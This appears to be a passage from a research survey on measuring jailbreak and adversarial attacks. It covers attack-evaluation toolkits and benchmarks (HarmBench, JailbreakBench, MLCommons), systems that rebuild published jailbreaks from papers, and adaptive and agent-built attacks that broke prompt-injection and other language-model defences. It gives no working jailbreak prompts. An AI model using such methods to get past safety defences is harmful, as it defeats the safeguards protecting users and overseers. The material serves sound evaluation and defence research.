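*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) implements many of these recommendations in software. The toolbox contains 12 attacks and six sets of requests, and a companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges.

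| Possible error | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | Prevents it for supported models by supplying corrected templates |
| Input that no user could type | Rejects it during the attack |
| Changed selection or order of requests | Prevents it by using a fixed random seed |
| Replies that change when the model processes several requests together | Makes them less common with its own generation code |
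| Unreported number format | Requires the evaluator to choose one |
| Date inserted by a template | Records the exact tokens that the model received |
| Unequal computation | Records queries, time and arithmetic operations, but leaves it to the evaluator to match them |
| Different judge from the original study | Prints a warning |

The accounting separates the computation used to find a prompt from the computation used to sample replies. GCG uses most of its computation for the search and Best-of-N uses most of its computation for sampling, so a single total would hide which attack needs less computation for a particular attacker.

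*AdversariaLLM* filters out impossible inputs by checking the whole conversation, because tokenisers can merge characters across a boundary, for example where a suffix meets the request. Earlier tools missed these merges because they turned only the suffix into text and back. On 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs, *AdversariaLLM* rejected 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of runs, and in some cases the new filter rejected up to 15% more candidates.

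Together, the token corrections raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by up to 28 points. The earlier experiment with the missing space showed the same gap on the same model, so this result is probably not independent evidence.

The new generation code brings batched replies closer to those the model gives when it processes requests one at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of batched replies matched the one-at-a-time replies, up from 19% with Hugging Face's standard function. Across six models, the average number of tokens before the first difference rose from 22.1 to 55.6. The paper reports a 2.12-fold improvement, but these averages give 2.5. More than half of the total gain came from R2D2, and Phi-3-mini did worse with the new code, falling from 54.5 tokens to 45.6.

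*JudgeZoo* (Beyer, 2025) warns evaluators when they run a judge with a different model from the one it originally used, a change that is easy to overlook. In one example, the judge originally used GPT-3.5, but the evaluator runs it with GPT-4o. The software names both models and warns that the results may differ from those in the original paper, but it does not measure the difference.

*AdversariaLLM* focuses on open-weight models because many of its attacks need access to the weights. It assumes that the defence is part of the model, so it does not directly support defences that alter requests or filter replies outside the model. Its developers acknowledge that results may vary slightly between machines even with identical seeds.

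### Variation from hardware and batch size

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on the graphics card and on the batch size (the number of requests the model processes together). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the cause of such variation when a model runs on a single card. The reply usually stays the same, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the reply.

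The effect on ordinary tasks can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites evaluations in which accuracy varied by more than ten percentage points between repeated runs at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token. Refusals seem to be more stable. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same requests to three small models under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety verdicts changed. A reviewer read 63 apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which reduced the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the rest were refusals that the model had reworded.

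In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. It was highest in models whose replies often changed in other ways, so an evaluator could use these changes to decide which models to test more closely. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspected cases on an H100 card. With standard software, 22 verdicts changed, but none changed with routines that give the same result at any batch size.

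At these rates, batch size would change at most two or three verdicts in 100, so it can't explain the 28-point gap caused by the missing space. But these figures come from fixed requests. An attack such as GCG builds each step on the one before, so an early difference could change the rest of the search. Repeating the attack a few times on the same machine and then on another would show whether this affects the results.

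### Checks to run before accepting a result

A program could run the following checks on saved files or a small number of extra replies, without repeating the attack.

| Stage | Check | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Compare them with the published set | Undocumented selection |
| Template | Compare the model's full input with the developer's format, token by token | Missing system message, wrong turn markers |
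| Attack | Convert the whole conversation to text and back to tokens | Input that no user could type |
| Attack | Compare the target phrase with the start of the model's own replies | Missing space, unnatural target |
| Replies | Generate a sample again, one request at a time | Batching errors |
| Replies | Check that each reply has an end-of-turn token | Replies cut short |
| Judge | Count missing verdicts | Judge refusals recorded as failed attacks |
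| Judge | Compare its name with those of the attack's helper models | An attack tuned to its own judge |
| Judge | Run it on replies with known human labels | High error rate |

Nguyen and colleagues disclose the shared-model problem in their own study, where Qwen3-30B both guided PAIR and judged the final replies. The last check still requires human labels, but a program can reuse them whenever the judge's version or instructions change.

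Some of the checks for image attacks have no established equivalent for jailbreaks. *AdversariaLLM* saves the loss, tokens, replies and judge scores at every step, so a program could compute something like the failure indicators of Pintor and colleagues, but there are no validated thresholds for deciding from the loss that a jailbreak attack has failed. *AdversariaLLM* also tests the prompt at every step by default, which avoids missing a jailbreak that the search finds and then discards.

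A falling loss is also weaker evidence for language models than for images. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks and found that human ratings of harm changed little as the search went on. An evaluator who has a reference run can still use the loss to find a fault. In the experiment with the missing space, the correct version's loss quickly fell to less than half that of the faulty one.

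There is no standard planted-example test for jailbreaks either. The closest recent tool, JudgeStressTest from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tests the judge rather than the attack. It contains 971 human-labelled replies that at most one of the judges classified correctly. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge was usually wrong too, with an accuracy as low as 17%, so a majority vote would not have corrected these mistakes.

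## Reproducing published jailbreak results under a fixed protocol

A sound evaluation run may still not be comparable with a published one. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two ASRs can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. A new drug is not shown to be better if its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. They found mismatches of this kind in well-cited jailbreak studies, and a larger sample does not correct them.

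Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to remove the mismatches by standardizing the test procedure. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) added a public store of jailbreak prompts. The table lists the settings such a framework has to hold constant, with evidence that each one matters.

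| Setting | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A rewriting attack on Vicuna succeeded on 58% of newly written requests and 83% of those taken from AdvBench | Chao and colleagues |
| Target version | Suffixes that had worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 worked on about 5% after their release | Chao and colleagues |
| System prompt | Leaving out the system message clearly weakened a suffix search | Beyer and colleagues |
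| Decoding | Higher temperatures spread out the success probabilities of individual requests | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Answer length | With phrase-matching judges, it changed ASR by up to 30% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Query budget | A different number and arrangement of attempts reversed the order of two attacks | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Judge | A phrase-matching judge agreed with human labels on 56% of cases, and Llama-3-70B on 91% | Chao and colleagues |

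The protocol has to fix the decoding settings and the number of attempts together. Suppose a model has a single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 20% under two different decoding settings. Under the first, it always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest. Under the second, it answers every request 20% of the time. After ten attempts per request, the first ASR is still 20%, but the second is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

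### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Researchers may develop attacks and defences on 100 of them and must keep the other 410 for testing. Models generate up to 512 tokens with greedy decoding, and a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judges most replies. Mazeika and colleagues used this procedure to compare 18 attacks on 33 models. All the models were vulnerable to at least one attack, though every attack did badly against at least one model.

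JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. It fixes the system prompts, sets the temperature to 0 and the default answer length to 150 tokens, and uses Llama-3-70B as the judge. Chao and colleagues left the attack code and its settings free so that researchers could adapt their attacks to each defence.

Results can be compared within a benchmark but not between benchmarks. GCG, a suffix search attack, had an attack success rate of 31.8% on Llama 2 7B in HarmBench and 3% on the same model in JailbreakBench. The two benchmarks use different requests, answer lengths and judges. Chao and colleagues attribute their low GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, but no experiment has tested these causes separately.

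For each submitted attack, JailbreakBench stores the prompts, replies and verdicts, along with the attack's settings and query counts. Anyone can therefore resend the same prompts and rerun the judge without repeating the resource-intensive search that produced them. Resending the prompts showed the researchers that the suffixes had stopped working on GPT-3.5. Since the prompts were the same, the model must have changed, probably through a safety update. The researchers also found that running a model through a hosting service instead of locally changed ASR by at most one to three points.

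The stored query counts need more careful interpretation because they can omit queries used to develop an attack. For example, the average of two queries for a random-search attack to break Vicuna excludes those used to develop the attack's prompt template and starting suffix.

### Rebuilding attacks from papers with Jailbreak Foundry

Stored prompts can show whether an old result still holds, but testing a published attack on a new model usually requires working code. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, describe a system that writes this code from the paper. Every attack has to follow a shared code contract, which specifies its inputs and outputs and requires it to declare its parameters. A common library handles access to models, logging and cost. Three language models then do most of the work:

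1. Planner: reads the paper, and the official code if there is any, and writes a specification of the attack's steps, prompts and default settings.
2. Coder: turns the specification into a module and checks that it runs on at least one example.
3. Auditor: compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it. If a step is missing or a parameter differs, the coder has to revise the module, up to a fixed number of rounds.
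4. Matched test: a common test harness runs the module with the paper's requests, target model and, where feasible, judge.
5. Repair: if the new ASR is more than 10 points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and gets one chance to fix it.

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks, counting variants separately, from 26 papers. They had official code for 22 of the attacks and only the paper for the other eight. The first three stages took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

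| Reproduced ASR compared with published ASR | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| More than 10 points higher | 4 |
| 5 to 10 points higher | 1 |
| Within 5 points | 18 |
| 5 to 10 points lower | 5 |
| More than 10 points lower | 2 |

The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged +0.26. Their average absolute value is 5.7 points in the paper but 5.9 when recalculated from the listed ASRs, because three of the printed differences are wrong.

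The average difference between reproduced and published ASRs is close to zero partly because opposite errors cancel. Based on the listed ASRs, attacks with official code averaged two points above the published figures, and those without it averaged 4.5 points below. In a separate test on five attacks, the mean ASR was 66.5% when the system had only the papers and 86.3% when it also had the code, compared with a published mean of 77.0%. The ASR of one multi-turn attack fell 49 points without its code. Papers often omit details that can determine whether an attack works, such as retry rules and output formats.

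The reproduction exceeded the published result most on an obfuscation attack, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it. The new version retried failed generations more persistently, which made it stronger than the original. The reproduction fell furthest short on an attack that rewords the request. The new version's main logic matched the official code, so Fang and colleagues suspect that differences in message formatting, answer length and the provider's software caused the gap.

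### What agreement with a published number proves

Modules were chosen for repair by comparing their ASR with the published figure, so a match is weaker evidence than if that figure had played no part in building the module. The repair stage ran on six attacks and reduced their mean shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the overall average difference would have been roughly −1.5 to −2 points instead of +0.26. The repairs may well have removed real bugs, but there was no similar stage for finding mistakes in modules that scored too high. A stricter test would hide the published figure until the code was final.

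Half of the published attack success rates were above 90%. Two quite different attacks can both come close to 100% against a weak target, so matching such a high rate is weak evidence that the code is faithful. Fang and colleagues also compared each attack on only one model, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old.

In three cases the original study used human reviewers and the reproduction used GPT-4o, so similar figures may not measure the same thing. When both studies use the same automatic judge, they share its mistakes, so the reproduction will closely match the original ASR even if it is inflated.

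Small differences are also hard to interpret. With 100 requests and a true ASR of 80%, two independent runs of the same attack would differ by about 4.5 points on average. Most of the 18 closest matches are therefore as close as one could expect, while a gap of 16 or 20 points needs an explanation.

Comparing the code gives more direct evidence. Fang and colleagues scored four modules against the official versions on eight criteria, including control flow, prompts and search budget. All four passed, with scores between 12 and 16 out of 16. One scored 13 although its ASR was 13.5 points above the published figure, so a faithful module can still produce a different ASR. The system's developers did this audit themselves, and it covered four of the 30 attacks.

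A failed reproduction doesn't prove that the paper was wrong. When the researchers replaced the planner with another language model, the conversation attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, but it was still 94% when they removed the planner altogether.

Agreement with the published attack success rate (ASR) is good evidence that a module works about as well as the original attack in one setting, which makes it a usable baseline. It doesn't show that the published ASR measured harmful answers correctly, or that the attack works in other settings. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, the attacks' ASRs on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%.

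### The MLCommons benchmark and the Resilience Gap

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports failing to reproduce some published attack success rates. It attributes the failures to differing definitions of success, newer target models and attacks that transfer poorly from the model they were built for. The benchmark instead measures how much a common set of attacks changes each model's behaviour.

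The developers used a paired design. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, to eight open-weight models, then disguised the same requests with known jailbreak techniques and sent them again under the same conditions. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. The analysis covers 11 attacks. The developers dropped a twelfth because the judge could not assess it properly.

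The Resilience Gap is the fall in the non-violating response rate (NVR), the share of replies that do not break the benchmark's safety standard:

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}} .$$

Across all models, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points. Reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) of 18.65% would have attributed to the attacks many failures that happen without them.

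The judge, an ensemble of language models, scores each reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe. The benchmark grades a model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good" and 3 or more is "Poor". The benchmark uses the same reference and thresholds with and without the attacks.

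The average gap describes few of the models well. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the mean for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the eight models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack.

A negative gap could mean that the model recognised the attack, that it failed to understand the disguised request, or that the judge failed to understand the reply. The benchmark does not yet distinguish between these explanations. Disguising harmless requests in the same way would help, because a model that understands them should answer normally.

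Averaging over attacks also hides the most effective ones. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, while the rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small text perturbations were between 12.0% and 14.9%. The gap between role-play alone and the overall baseline would be about 25 points. The average understates the risk because an attacker would choose that family.

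### How uncertain the gap is

The benchmark gives no margins of error. Each hazard's baseline is calculated from 192 replies, 24 from each of eight models. For violent crimes, the reported 1.56% is three unsafe replies. Even if all 192 replies were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 4.5%.

The judge's errors are a larger problem. Its false-positive rate was 37.9% on a human-labelled calibration set, but it must have been lower on the full benchmark. Otherwise the judge would have marked at least 37.9% of replies unsafe, about twice the rate reported under attack. The calibration replies were probably harder to judge, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the gap.

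If a judge's error rate differs between plain and disguised requests, the judge can report a gap in unsafe replies where none exists. For example, if it wrongly flagged 2% of replies to plain requests and 10% of replies under attack, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would show a gap of eight percentage points.

Judge errors can change a model's grade, although the developers expect the comparison with a reference model to absorb some of the error that all models share. For example, suppose the reference model gives unsafe replies 5% of the time and another model does so 20% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured rates are then 9.25% and 22%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2.4 and the grade improves from "Poor" to "Fair".

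One of the safeguards also failed. Models used to build the attacks are not supposed to be tested, but Qwen 2.5 7B was. It had generated prompts for one attack and was one of three models on which the developers chose the most effective attack settings. They didn't notice its role in generating prompts until after the run. They estimate that removing that attack would not change the model's grade, but removing it would not correct for the choice of settings. Before the run, the next version will check the list of models to be tested against the list of models used to build the attacks.

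### What each framework controls

| Framework | Enforced by code or organisers | Only documented | What a user can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Requests, greedy decoding, 512-token answers, judge | Ban on tuning to the test requests | Attack, its computation, model and defence |
| JailbreakBench | Requests, system prompts, temperature 0, judge | Attack settings, query counts, ban on using the official judge in an attack | Attack code and settings, query budget, hosted or local model |
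| Jailbreak Foundry | Module format, data format, logging | Match with the paper's settings, substituted judges | Judge, requests, attempts per request, attack parameters |
| MLCommons benchmark | Requests, attacks, judge, same generation settings in both conditions | In this version, separation of attack-building models from tested models | Nothing in the official run |

None of the four gives all attacks the same query budget. Fang and colleagues keep each paper's budget so that the attack stays faithful to the original, and plot attack success rate against tokens used. To compare the attacks' efficiency, an evaluator has to rerun them with equal query budgets.

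### Fixed protocols and adaptive attackers

If every model faces a different attack, a difference in attack success rate (ASR) may reflect the attackers' effort instead of the models' robustness. This is a reason to use the same attacks on every model, as the MLCommons benchmark does. A fixed set also lets a developer check whether a new version of a model has become easier to break.

The argument against a fixed protocol is that real attackers adapt. Chao and colleagues tested a defence that runs the model on ten slightly scrambled copies of each prompt. It cut GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 80% to 4%, but the suffixes had been made for the undefended model. They point out that such a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Developers can also train models against fixed attacks. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, to resist GCG. This cut GCG's ASR to 5.9%, but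 robustness improved less against attacks that work differently.

Most of the conflict disappears if a protocol fixes the requests, the attacker's access, the query budget and the judge, but leaves the method of attack open. JailbreakBench comes close to this, although it sets no query budget and forbids attackers to change the system prompt or write the start of the model's reply. A low attack success rate under fixed attacks can then be used for comparisons, but a claim that a defence is robust requires testing with an attack designed against that defence. AI agents can now help to produce such attacks.

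### Publishing or withholding the attacks

Chao and colleagues publish their jailbreak prompts. They argue that most attack code is already public, that a web search finds most of the information the prompts elicit, and that developers can train models on the prompts to make them safer. They showed the prompts to leading AI companies before releasing them. Publishing the prompts also lets anyone check the results.

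MLCommons withholds the prompts, code, exact attack settings, and the judge's component models and instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues that nobody can withdraw published attacks or centrally patch open-weight models. Developers could also train on known prompts or tune a model to satisfy a known judge, raising their scores without improving safety in general.

Jailbreak Foundry provides evidence for both positions. If software can rebuild many attacks from their papers in half an hour, withholding the code of a published attack offers limited protection. But in the five-attack test, attacks rebuilt without the official code were about 20 points weaker, so withholding it makes misuse somewhat harder. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system, whose code is public, may also make misuse easier.

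The risk that models will be trained on known prompts is a reason to keep at least some test prompts private, even when the attack method is well known and an attacker could easily rebuild them. However, outsiders then cannot check the results for themselves. MLCommons offers authorised auditors and researchers controlled access to its full records, and a member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. An independent group could rerun a sample of the private prompts and relabel the replies by hand, which would test the reported gap without publishing any attacks.

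## Automating attacks tailored to a defence

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence as well as the attack's settings, so it cannot be determined from the attack's configuration file alone. PGD with 100 steps and cross-entropy loss is a reasonable attack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, which has no extra component to adapt to, but it is ineffective against a defence that masks its gradients.

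A program can still collect partial evidence. It can check that the attack accounts for every component of the defence, and the transfer-failure indicator detects some omissions. It can also check that the code uses BPDA for any component that has no derivative, compare the adaptive attack's success rate with that of a standard attack, or just check that a paper reports an adaptive attack.

None of this shows that the attack is strong. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection for AI agents and includes a table of adaptive attacks. On one benchmark, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 41% to 86% against an undefended agent and from 12.5% to 29.5% against MELON, another defence. Its success rate against APEX stayed at 0%. A program could find this table and confirm that the adapted attack was stronger than the original. But Nasr and colleagues reached 76% against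 MELON without using any knowledge of how it works, and 95% with full knowledge. The two tests used different set-ups, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much stronger attacks exist and that 0% may understate the risk to APEX as well.

### Searching over the parts of an attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the defences they broke in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, set out to automate part of the work. They observed that adaptive attacks often combine the same techniques in different ways, so a program can search through the combinations. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), needs the defended model's code but not its training data. The search space has three parts:

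- Attack algorithms: eight existing attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, with their settings. A³ can add random starts, repetitions and gradient averaging (EoT), and can run several attacks in sequence.
- Network transformations: A³ can remove a layer if its input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA with one of three stand-ins for a component, either the identity function or a network of one or two layers trained to imitate the component.
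- Loss functions: the loss can be targeted or untargeted, and can use logits or probabilities. Some losses instead make the image's internal features resemble those of a normal image from another class.

A³ computes adversarial examples on the transformed network but counts only those that also fool the original. A bad transformation can therefore weaken the attack but cannot produce a false success.

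1. Transformation: try APGD with each possible transformation and keep the most effective.
2. Candidates: test 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model uses the results so far to suggest the next combination.
3. Selection: keep the best quarter, double the number of images and test again, until one attack remains.
4. Sequence: add this attack to the sequence, set aside the images it broke, and return to line 2 until the sequence contains three attacks.

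This procedure tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, 16 on 200 and 4 on 400, a total of 11,200 single-image attacks for each place in the sequence. Testing all 64 candidates on the full CIFAR-10 test set would take 640,000.

Yao and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defences with components that have no derivative. A³ lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack on ten defences, and the two tools differed by at most 0.7 points on the other 14. The table shows some of the results, with times in minutes on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

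| Defence | AutoAttack: robust accuracy | AutoAttack: time | A³: robust accuracy | A³: search time | A³: attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon et al. | 59.53% | 638 | 59.51% | 575 | 282 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 19.82% | 49 | 11.11% | 189 | 22 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 64.91% | 157 | 63.56% | 179 | 100 |
| The same model, longer time limit | 64.91% | 157 | 17.70% | 1,548 | 2,280 |
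| Stutz et al., three attacks | 77.64% | 101 | 39.54% | 296 | 108 |
| Stutz et al., eight attacks | 77.64% | 101 | 26.87% | 659 | 205 |

The paper describes A³'s attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack where the two are similarly strong, but this excludes the time spent searching for the attacks. On five leading RobustBench models, A³ took about 79 hours including the search, compared with 57 hours for AutoAttack, and lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. These models differ from earlier ones mainly in their training, and every attack A³ found for them was a variation of APGD. Tailoring the attack therefore adds little for such models.

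It matters much more for unusual defences. Stutz and colleagues built a model that rejects low-confidence inputs, and designed a loss by hand to evaluate it. A³ selected a similar loss against this model. Its sequence of eight attacks reduced robust accuracy to 26.87%, compared with 31.6% for the hand-designed attack and several black-box attacks combined. This result supports Pintor and colleagues' earlier warning about the model.

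The outcome can depend heavily on the search budget, as it did for the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model. With the usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack, A³ seemed to confirm AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure. With a limit of 30 seconds, robust accuracy fell by another 46 points. The longer search and attack took almost 64 hours.

Attacks designed by people still did slightly better in some cases. Against the defence called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, A³ left 3.07% robust accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues had reached 0%. Yao and colleagues removed NES, a gradient-free attack, from the search space before testing a k-Winners-Take-All model that NES was known to break. A³ found a substitute that left 2.31% robust accuracy, compared with 0.16% with NES. A³ can sometimes work around a missing technique, but its developers still expect experts to invent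 new ones. Their results narrow the claim of Tramèr and colleagues without refuting it, because a program can choose among known techniques, but someone must add them first.

### Building attack ensembles automatically

A simpler approach is to automate the choice of attacks in a suite. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, introduced AutoAE, which builds an ensemble one attack at a time. Let Q(A) be the share of images that an ensemble A breaks. AutoAE adds the attack a and number of steps t that maximise

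$$\frac{Q(A\oplus\langle a,t\rangle)-Q(A)}{t},$$

where ⊕ means adding the attack to the ensemble. Suppose one candidate would break five more images in 50 steps and another would break ten more in 200 steps. AutoAE chooses the first, because it gains 0.1 images per step instead of 0.05. It stops when no attack breaks any more images or when the next addition would exceed the limit on steps.

The ensemble built by this greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of steps. The guarantee holds because an attack gains nothing from an image that another attack has already broken, so the benefit of adding an attack never increases as the ensemble grows. It covers only the model and images used to build the ensemble, and does not extend to a new defence or to attacks outside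 the pool.

Liu and colleagues built one attack ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using two older adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. Construction took about half as many GPU hours as Composite Adversarial Attack, an earlier automatic method. They then ran the ensembles unchanged on 45 leading RobustBench defences. For 29 defences they found a lower robust accuracy than any previous attack had, but only three of the reductions exceeded half a percentage point. The largest was from 67.68% to 64.40%.

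The small improvements are evidence that AutoAttack's figures for most of these models are close to what standard attacks can achieve. RobustBench largely excludes unusual defences, so these results do not show that AutoAE would work on them. AutoAE cannot transform the network or adapt the attack to a detector.

The paper also reports that an ensemble built specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model reduced its robust accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. A 20-point drop is implausible because the ensemble contains only standard attacks from the same pool. The result would be strong evidence for tailoring if someone else reproduced it, but it isn't reliable until then.

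### AI agents that attack published defences

A³ and AutoAE combine existing attacks, whereas an AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents succeed at this, using a benchmark of 75 implementations of image-classifier defences. Of these, 51 are real research code and 24 are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse, as exercises for a Google self-study course.

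The researchers filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 that had public code and described sufficiently different defences. They could run the code from only 46 of these, mostly because the rest relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions.

An agent receives the defence's code, a working function that returns the model's outputs, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered versions of the images. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy without an attack. General-purpose coding agents broke no defences, so the researchers built an agent that divides the work into four steps:

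1. Run the defended model on an image and obtain its outputs.
2. Make the model differentiable.
3. Try FGSM, the one-step attack, to test whether the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend the attack to many steps, as in PGD.

The table shows the share of defences that agents broke. The last two rows come from the final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

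| Agent | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The 13% is uncertain, because the first version of the paper reports six broken defences out of 51 (12%) in one place and nine (18%) in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than its successor on the exercises and worse on research code, but with so few defences, either difference could be due to chance. Each agent's gap between exercises and research code is too large to be due to chance, so a high score on tidy exercises is poor evidence that an agent can evaluate a new defence from its developers' own code.

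Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at each of the four steps. Of the 40 research implementations it did not break, it could not get 20 to run in the required form and could not make another nine differentiable. For nine more, the gradient did not lead to a working FGSM attack, and on the other two it failed only at the last step. None of the agents in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that this old version of the library does not have.

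A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the defences are partly robust. One is adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training. Two models trained this way kept 56% and 60% robust accuracy under AutoAE's ensemble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the robust accuracy of the benchmark's version to 61%. This counts as a failure, although a much lower figure may not be achievable.

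These success rates are from 2025. Nobody appears to have published results on the benchmark for models released in 2026, but current agents would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), for example, AI agents working without human help developed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models.

### Twelve language-model defences re-tested

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, filter inputs and outputs, or rely on a check the attacker is not supposed to know about.

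Adaptive attacks removed most of the reported protection. Two of the defences that add instructions had allowed as few as 1% of a standard benchmark's fixed attacks to succeed, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For one defence based on training, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2% to 96%. Even the most resistant of the four filters let 71% of attacks through.

Some developers test a defence only on old attack prompts, and may have used similar prompts to build it. Others run a general attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence or giving it much computation. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

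The study does not show how hard each defence is to break, because the researchers deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the results do not rank them.

Automated attacks missed some weaknesses that people found. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one search with the combined efforts of many people, so it does not mean that a typical person would beat the automated search.

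*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates adaptive attacks against defences for AI agents. It got past four of five defences that had blocked nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks. The exception was Progent, which restricts what an agent's tools may do. The paper found that defences built into the system around the model were more likely to hold than those that rely on the model to recognise an attack.

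### An automated attacker as a required check

A conference or company could require developers to run an automated attacker on every new defence. This would be a good way to reject weak defences, but passing the test would be poor evidence that a defence is strong.

A successful attack on an image classifier proves that the tested model is vulnerable within the budget, but other versions of the defence may not be. Carlini and colleagues caution that succeeding on their benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because they may have used poor settings or simplified it. A required check should therefore use the developers' own trained model. For language models, someone also has to check the judge's verdicts, as Nasr and colleagues did by hand.

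An agent's failure to break a defence is much weaker evidence. The agents in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* left EMPIR with 73.7% accuracy, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 1.5%. They left the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence with 83.7%, although a hand-built attack had reduced it to 11.3%. An automated check that counted these failures as passes would have accepted both broken defences.

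Evaluators should report how far the attacking agent got. If the agent never ran the model, its failure is not evidence of robustness. Failure is stronger evidence if the agent built an attack that ran correctly and it can break similar defences with known weaknesses. Evaluators could use such defences to estimate how often the agent misses a weakness, but the estimate may be too low if the agent learned the published attacks during training. In 2025, giving agents the attack papers did not significantly improve their results, though this may not hold for newer models.

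The cost of running an agent is not a serious obstacle. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the cost per defence ranged from $0.51 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for OpenAI's o1. A lack of code that others can run may be a bigger obstacle, since the researchers got fewer than a quarter of the 211 defences to work.

Carlini and colleagues do not limit the attacker's resources but ask researchers to report failed attempts, running time and cost. For a search such as A³, a report should list the search time separately from the final attack time, along with the limit per image and the number of candidates. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a high robust accuracy reflects a strong defence or a short search. For an agent, the report should also name the model and the software around it, since the four-step design made a large difference. The public *Traces for Automatic Exploitation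 of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides logs for individual defences that show what each agent tried.

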